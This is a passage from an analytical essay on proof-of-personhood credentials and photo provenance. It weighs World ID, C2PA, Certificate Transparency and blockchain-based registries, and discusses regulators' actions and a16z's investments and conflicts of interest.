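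Regulators have objected mostly to how World collects and keeps this data. Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting it in March 2024. In January 2025 Brazil's agency barred World from paying people for scans, because payment could keep them from consenting freely. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had gathered there. That July, Biometric Update reported that World had paused its scans in Germany to update the Orb and might face a cease-and-desist order in the Philippines. The Philippine privacy commission issued the order that autumn. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that governments had already lifted some restrictions.

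The most important dispute for the design is with Bavaria's data protection authority, which oversees World for the EU. In December 2024 it ordered World to give people a proper way to have their iris data deleted. World appealed, asking for a ruling on whether its technology makes the data anonymous. If split codes are still personal data, people have a right to have them erased. But someone who erased their code could enrol again as a new person, perhaps after a forum had banned them, so the right to erasure conflicts with the promise of one ID per person.

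### One account and fewer pseudonyms

Suppose the resident works for the city and wants two accounts on the flood forum, one in her own name and one for criticising the city's response. She can open both today, but under a strict limit of one account per person she would have to choose, even though the forum never learns who she is.

Buterin focused on this in his second essay, *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025). He accepts that zero-knowledge proofs solve many privacy problems, but argues that a strict limit could push people to do everything under one public identity. The proofs also don't protect people if a government or employer forces them to hand over their secret, because whoever holds it may be able to identify their accounts.

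Buterin's ideal is a system in which a few identities are cheap but a large number are very expensive. He suggests that the cost of N identities should grow roughly as N². If the first cost $1, two would cost $4 and 10,000 would cost $100 million. In a rental market the cost grows only in proportion to N, so the attacker on the flood forum could rent 10,000 for $300,000. An issuer can't simply charge Buterin's prices, because it would have to know that the same person was making all the purchases.

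Sites could reduce the problem by letting each credential holder open three unlinked accounts, an option Adler and colleagues point out. The attacker's $30 would then buy three accounts instead of one. At $10 each, they would still be a hundred times the price without any ID, so this seems a good trade for many forums.

### Credentials from several issuers

*Personhood credentials*, whose authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, a16z crypto, several universities and elsewhere, also describes a more general way to avoid a single global ID. It defines a personhood credential by two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and people can use it under a different pseudonym on every service. Nobody should be able to link those pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services work together.

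Governments, companies, nonprofits and groups of organisations could all issue credentials. They could check that each person enrols only once by using biometrics, existing documents, or a "web of trust", in which existing members vouch for newcomers. For example, a state could offer a credential to everyone who has a tax number and record only that the number had been used, not which credential it produced. A web of trust is good at showing that someone exists but worse at showing that they have enrolled only once, because separate circles of friends can each vouch for the same person.

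Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, so that someone who distrusts the Orb can use a passport instead. That would also help the newcomer whom World wrongly refuses. If the forum accepts three issuers, one person may be able to get three accounts, but not 10,000. The paper takes no position on which system is best, and its authors disagreed about whether to build on biometrics, government documents or personal connections.

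*On AI & personhood credentials*, a16z crypto's summary of the paper, describes proof of personhood as a related idea that "would require a more global, biometrics-based approach". This is narrower than the paper's position. Adler and colleagues say that proof-of-personhood systems often aim for global uniqueness and sometimes use biometrics, while their own definition requires neither.

This check doesn't require a blockchain either. In the paper's example, the issuer keeps a list of public keys, and each enrolled person adds one key to it. A visitor then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that they hold the secret key for one of the keys on the list. A tax office could keep that list on an ordinary server.

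## What a blockchain adds to signatures and certificates

A tax office that keeps the list on its own server could also remove a troublesome journalist, charge websites to read the list or take it offline. This risk is a16z crypto's main reason for wanting proof of personhood on a blockchain. In its February 2026 post, it warns that central issuers can "revoke access, impose fees, or abet surveillance", and that whoever controls identity in effect controls who can take part online.

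Jay Drain Jr. and Scott Duke Kominers describe two more advantages in *AI x crypto crossovers*, a June 2025 post from a16z crypto. People can take an onchain credential to any service, including ones that don't exist yet, and a service can accept it without a gatekeeper's permission. Kominers makes a similar case for open registries of creative work, which any program could read.

C2PA has gatekeepers. Only products that go through its conformance programme can get a signing certificate. A publisher that also wants to sign in its own name pays from hundreds to low thousands of dollars a year for another certificate, according to IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026). C2PA's steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Dixon wants big tech companies to have less power.

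Portability is a weaker argument for a blockchain. Drain and Kominers compare an onchain credential to a driver's licence, which people can use anywhere. Driver's licences are portable because so many places accept them, even though a government office issues them and can revoke them.

The argument about permission is better. If the flood forum had to check every credential with one company's server, the company could cut the forum off or start charging five cents a check. Checking credentials against a public blockchain would prevent both, though the company could still refuse to enrol new people.

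### Backdating, deletion and split records

Dixon also says that blockchains protect the record itself. One way to test this is to ask which attacks would still work against an ordinary signature combined with a trusted timestamp, in which an independent service signs the photo's hash together with the current time.

Suppose the newspaper fakes a flood photo today and wants to pretend it has had the photo since last May. It can write any date into its own metadata, but an honest timestamp service will sign only today's date. Backdating works only if the service is dishonest or somebody steals its key. A blockchain protects against both, because an attacker would have to replace every block added since May. The newspaper could also get timestamps from two unrelated services. *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), by the human rights group WITNESS, describes how the app ProofMode combined the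 two approaches. ProofMode used one timestamp from Google and a less precise one from OpenTimestamps, a volunteer network that uses Bitcoin.

C2PA files have a different problem with dates. An attacker can swap the timestamp because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An honest timestamping service would supply only a later date, so the swap could make an old photo of a flood look recent. A public record would expose this if the newspaper had registered the photo at the time. Golaszewski and colleagues propose fixing the problem by putting timestamped statements inside the signed data, which needs no blockchain.

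Now suppose the photo is genuine and the newspaper, under pressure from the city, wants to deny publishing it. It can delete the picture, signature and timestamp from its servers. An onchain entry would survive, but nobody can reconstruct a picture from its hash, so the entry helps only if somebody has kept an exact copy of the file. If they also kept the signature and timestamp, they can prove that the newspaper published the photo without using the onchain entry.

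Timestamps don't stop a recordkeeper from showing different records to different people, which security researchers call a split view. The newspaper could show its readers one version of the flood photo and a court another, with a valid signature and timestamp on each.

Web browsers face a similar problem with certificate authorities, which have sometimes issued certificates for a website to the wrong people. Under Certificate Transparency, which all major browsers support, authorities must publish their certificates in append-only logs. Each log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash covers the whole log. To prove that the log includes an entry, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. For a billion entries, that takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-256. Outside monitors read the logs and warn website owners about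 certificates they didn't request. Rogue certificates in these logs helped to expose Symantec, the authority that had issued them.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show them to different visitors. Visitors can check that today's log extends the one they saw yesterday, but not that everyone else sees the same log. Treitz (2026) proves in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* that the basic system can identify whoever cheated only if the log is honest. With an audit that Google runs on data from Chrome users who opt in, the system can do so even if the log is dishonest.

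*Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) proposes a more general solution using witnesses. Each witness is an independent organisation that signs the log's latest hash after checking that it extends the previous one. Suppose there are ten witnesses and readers require seven signatures. An operator who wants readers to accept two versions of the log needs seven signatures on each, or 14 in total. If three witnesses are dishonest and sign both versions, and the other seven sign one each, the operator can get only 13. With four dishonest witnesses, the operator can get all 14.

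In *Catena*, Tomescu and Devadas use Bitcoin as the witness instead. The operator puts each new statement in a Bitcoin transaction that spends the output of the previous one. Bitcoin doesn't let anyone spend an output twice, so the operator can't add two different statements at the same point without splitting the Bitcoin blockchain. To check this, a reader's software needs about 35 MB of data, plus 600 bytes per statement. About a decade ago, Tomescu and Devadas put the fee at 7 to 12 cents per statement. One statement can hold a hash that covers 10,000 photos, so the cost per photo would be negligible. Readers have to wait about an hour before relying on a new statement.

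A blockchain therefore stops split views, as enough honest witnesses would, but without anyone having to choose witnesses, distribute their public keys or worry that one of their secret keys will leak. This matters little to the newspaper's readers, whose browsers already choose seven or eight log operators for them. It could matter more for a worldwide list of verified humans, because governments and companies may never agree on who should watch it. An issuer with a private list could show the flood forum 10,000 extra people and show auditors a version without them. On a blockchain, it would have to add the fake people publicly, although their entries would look like any others.

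### Three designs compared

| | Certificates with C2PA | Public append-only log | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues keys | Certificate authorities vouch for approved products and publishers | The same authorities; the log records what they issue | Anyone can create a key |
| Who can revoke them | The certificate authority | The certificate authority | Nobody can cancel a key, but its issuer or owner can post a notice withdrawing it |
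| What is public | The lists of trusted authorities and approved products | Every certificate or hash in the log | Every entry |
| Cost | Hundreds to low thousands of dollars a year for a publisher's certificate | Somebody has to pay for the logs and monitors | A fee per transaction, which many photos can share |
| If the owner loses a key | The authority checks who they are and certifies a new one | The same, and the replacement is public | The key is gone unless the owner arranged a way to recover it |

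The certificate authority is a gatekeeper, but if a thief steals the newspaper's signing key, it can also revoke the old certificate and issue another. With only a blockchain, the thief and the newspaper would hold the same key, and readers would need some other way to tell which of them had posted the withdrawal notice. Nikon also had to revoke its cameras' certificates after the pug picture, so viewers would be worse off if no company could revoke anything.

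### Somebody has to vouch first

Readers who use Catena still need to know which Bitcoin transaction began the newspaper's log. If a forger gives them a different one, they will follow the forger's log, and every check will succeed.

NFTs, blockchain tokens that stand for a digital item such as an artwork, have a similar problem. A token shows only which key created it, and people can make tokens for pictures they didn't draw. The crypto investment firm Grayscale overlooks this in the Milken Institute's *The Blockchain Solution for AI-Generated Deepfakes*, where it argues that NFTs already let anyone verify a work's creator.

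Ryan (2026) proposes in *The Birthmark Standard* that press freedom groups and fact-checkers run a shared ledger of photos, because journalists have seen platforms change their rules arbitrarily and bury news. The camera hashes the pixels and sends the ledger's servers an encrypted code based on tiny manufacturing differences in its sensor. The manufacturer decrypts the code and confirms that the camera is one of its own, without seeing the photo's hash. The hash goes onto the ledger once two servers and the manufacturer have approved the record.

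The manufacturer still vouches for the camera, but it can no longer see which photos its customers register or delete the records later. Ryan has built a prototype with a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. Recompressing a photo would break the match, as it does with other exact hashes, though Ryan says verification would survive all social media processing.

Ryan names WITNESS as the kind of group that could be trusted with the ledger, but WITNESS was sceptical of such arrangements in a 2019 report. It argued that a blockchain run by a few like-minded groups is easier to take over than Bitcoin, and that people who distrust the groups will distrust their records too. It also asked what advantage a consortium's blockchain would have over an ordinary shared database with timestamps.

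For that report, WITNESS interviewed companies that made tools for verifying photos and videos, many of which used blockchains. It accepted that a well-run blockchain was good at timestamping, but compared an onchain hash to a wax seal on an envelope, which shows whether anyone has opened the letter but not whether the letter is true. Its first question for developers was "Do you really need a blockchain?"

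### Rules that a community can change

Dixon writes in his book that blockchains can establish "inviolable rules in software". In her review for Citation Needed, Molly White objects that blockchain code changes regularly, and that Dixon himself describes how a community agrees on such changes. Dixon is more careful in his op-ed, where he says nobody can alter rules and records "without consensus". This concedes White's point but doesn't specify whose consensus counts.

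The WITNESS report gives two examples of this. In 2016 a hacker drained an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and Ethereum's developers and most of its users changed the rules to return the money. Those who objected kept using the old version, now called Ethereum Classic. In January 2019 attackers gained majority control of that smaller network and rewrote some of its records to spend the same coins twice.

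White's objection is strong against a promise that the rules will never change, but weaker against the claim that nobody can secretly alter an old photo's hash. Everyone could see the 2016 change, and anyone who kept the earlier records could still compare them with the new ones. The 2019 attack is more worrying for provenance, because the attackers didn't need the community's agreement. A newspaper should therefore prefer a large blockchain to a small one, which is a problem for startups that launch their own.

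White also complains that Dixon ignores earlier blockchain projects that tried the uses he recommends, including protection against forgery, and either failed to attract users or collapsed. Dixon needed to explain what would be different next time, though the earlier failures don't prove that another attempt would fail. He does say that new computing platforms can take decades to catch on. White answers that PCs and phones first needed better hardware, and that Dixon never identifies what blockchains still need.

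### What a16z owns

White also complains that the book praises companies a16z has backed without disclosing the investments. Her main example is Helium, a wireless network that Dixon says came closer than anyone else to creating a grassroots internet provider. a16z had invested millions of dollars in it. White says Helium's usage fees were around $1,150 a month while Dixon was writing, compared with a valuation of $1.2 billion.

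a16z has also invested in World and in Story, the examples Dixon used for personhood and for registering media. a16z crypto's February 2026 post uses World ID to illustrate how hard it is to get a second identity, and doesn't mention the stake. A general notice at the bottom links to a list of the firm's investments.

In October 2025, the firm's Speedrun programme for startups also invested $1 million in Doublespeed, which uses thousands of real phones to run fake social media accounts that pass off AI-generated advertising as human posts. Johnston (2026) describes this investment in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a survey for the Midas Project, which is critical of the firm. He also lists a platform hosting thousands of deepfake models, 96% of them aimed at identifiable women. a16z didn't respond to the group's request for comment.

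Doublespeed's business is a Sybil attack, so one part of a16z stands to profit from the attack and another from the defence. This is a good reason to doubt a16z's public spirit, but it isn't evidence that the defence fails, because a hash or a zero-knowledge proof works the same way whoever funds it. The conflict matters more for claims that readers can't check, such as Dixon's statement that a blockchain is the best way to prove someone is human, or his colleagues' forecast that wide adoption may be near.

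### What companies and lawmakers chose

Large companies have mostly chosen C2PA for provenance. Leica released the first consumer camera to support it in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). By July 2026, IPTC also listed cameras from Nikon, Canon and Sony, Google's Pixel phones, and AI tools from OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts. C2PA has more than 400 members besides those on its steering committee.

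None of this requires a blockchain, though the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* names Starling Lab and Numbers Protocol as projects that add one. A blockchain might also help recover lost manifests. Young and colleagues want more research into whether the stores that hold spare copies of manifests should be centralised or decentralised.

Lawmakers have not required a blockchain either. The EU's AI Act requires AI companies to mark synthetic media in a machine-readable form. California's AB 853, signed in October 2025, requires large platforms to show provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, starting in 2027. Starting in 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer such data. C2PA is well placed to benefit from both laws. Its success shows that camera makers and AI companies didn't need a blockchain to start signing media. But that success partly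 reflects the power of the companies behind C2PA, so it doesn't settle Dixon's argument about control.

Archives may have more use for a blockchain. Starling Lab has used cryptographic and blockchain tools to document war crimes in Syria and Ukraine, according to Stanford Engineering's *How cryptography and Web3 can help restore trust in digital media*. Years can pass between a recording and a trial, and the defence may accuse whoever stored the file of changing it. An onchain hash doesn't expire, but C2PA credentials can stop validating within a year, as those on the Arizona government image did. That image came from an office that handles elections, and Golaszewski and colleagues point out that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

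Blockchain services for ordinary users have done much worse than Dixon hoped. In his book, he expected them to challenge the big social networks, but Roberts (2026) writes in *Crypto is entering its ‘collared-shirt’ era says Andreessen Horowitz partner Guy Wuollet* that this era "has yet to materialize". Banks and fund managers have adopted the technology instead. In *A16z’s crypto predictions aged like milk*, Tomlin (2026) compares Dixon's hope of a billion daily crypto users with a16z's own 2025 estimate of 40 to 70 million monthly users. In June 2025, a16z crypto gave examples of Story in which artists licensed their styles for remixes and fans helped to create a science-fiction series, neither of which helps a viewer judge a news video.

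In the same post the firm admitted that it hadn't seen many uses of proof of personhood "with meaningful scale". World has since added Zoom and several financial companies. They are a better test of Dixon's idea than the number of people enrolled, because a credential is useful only where services check for it. But a company could run Zoom's face check without a blockchain.
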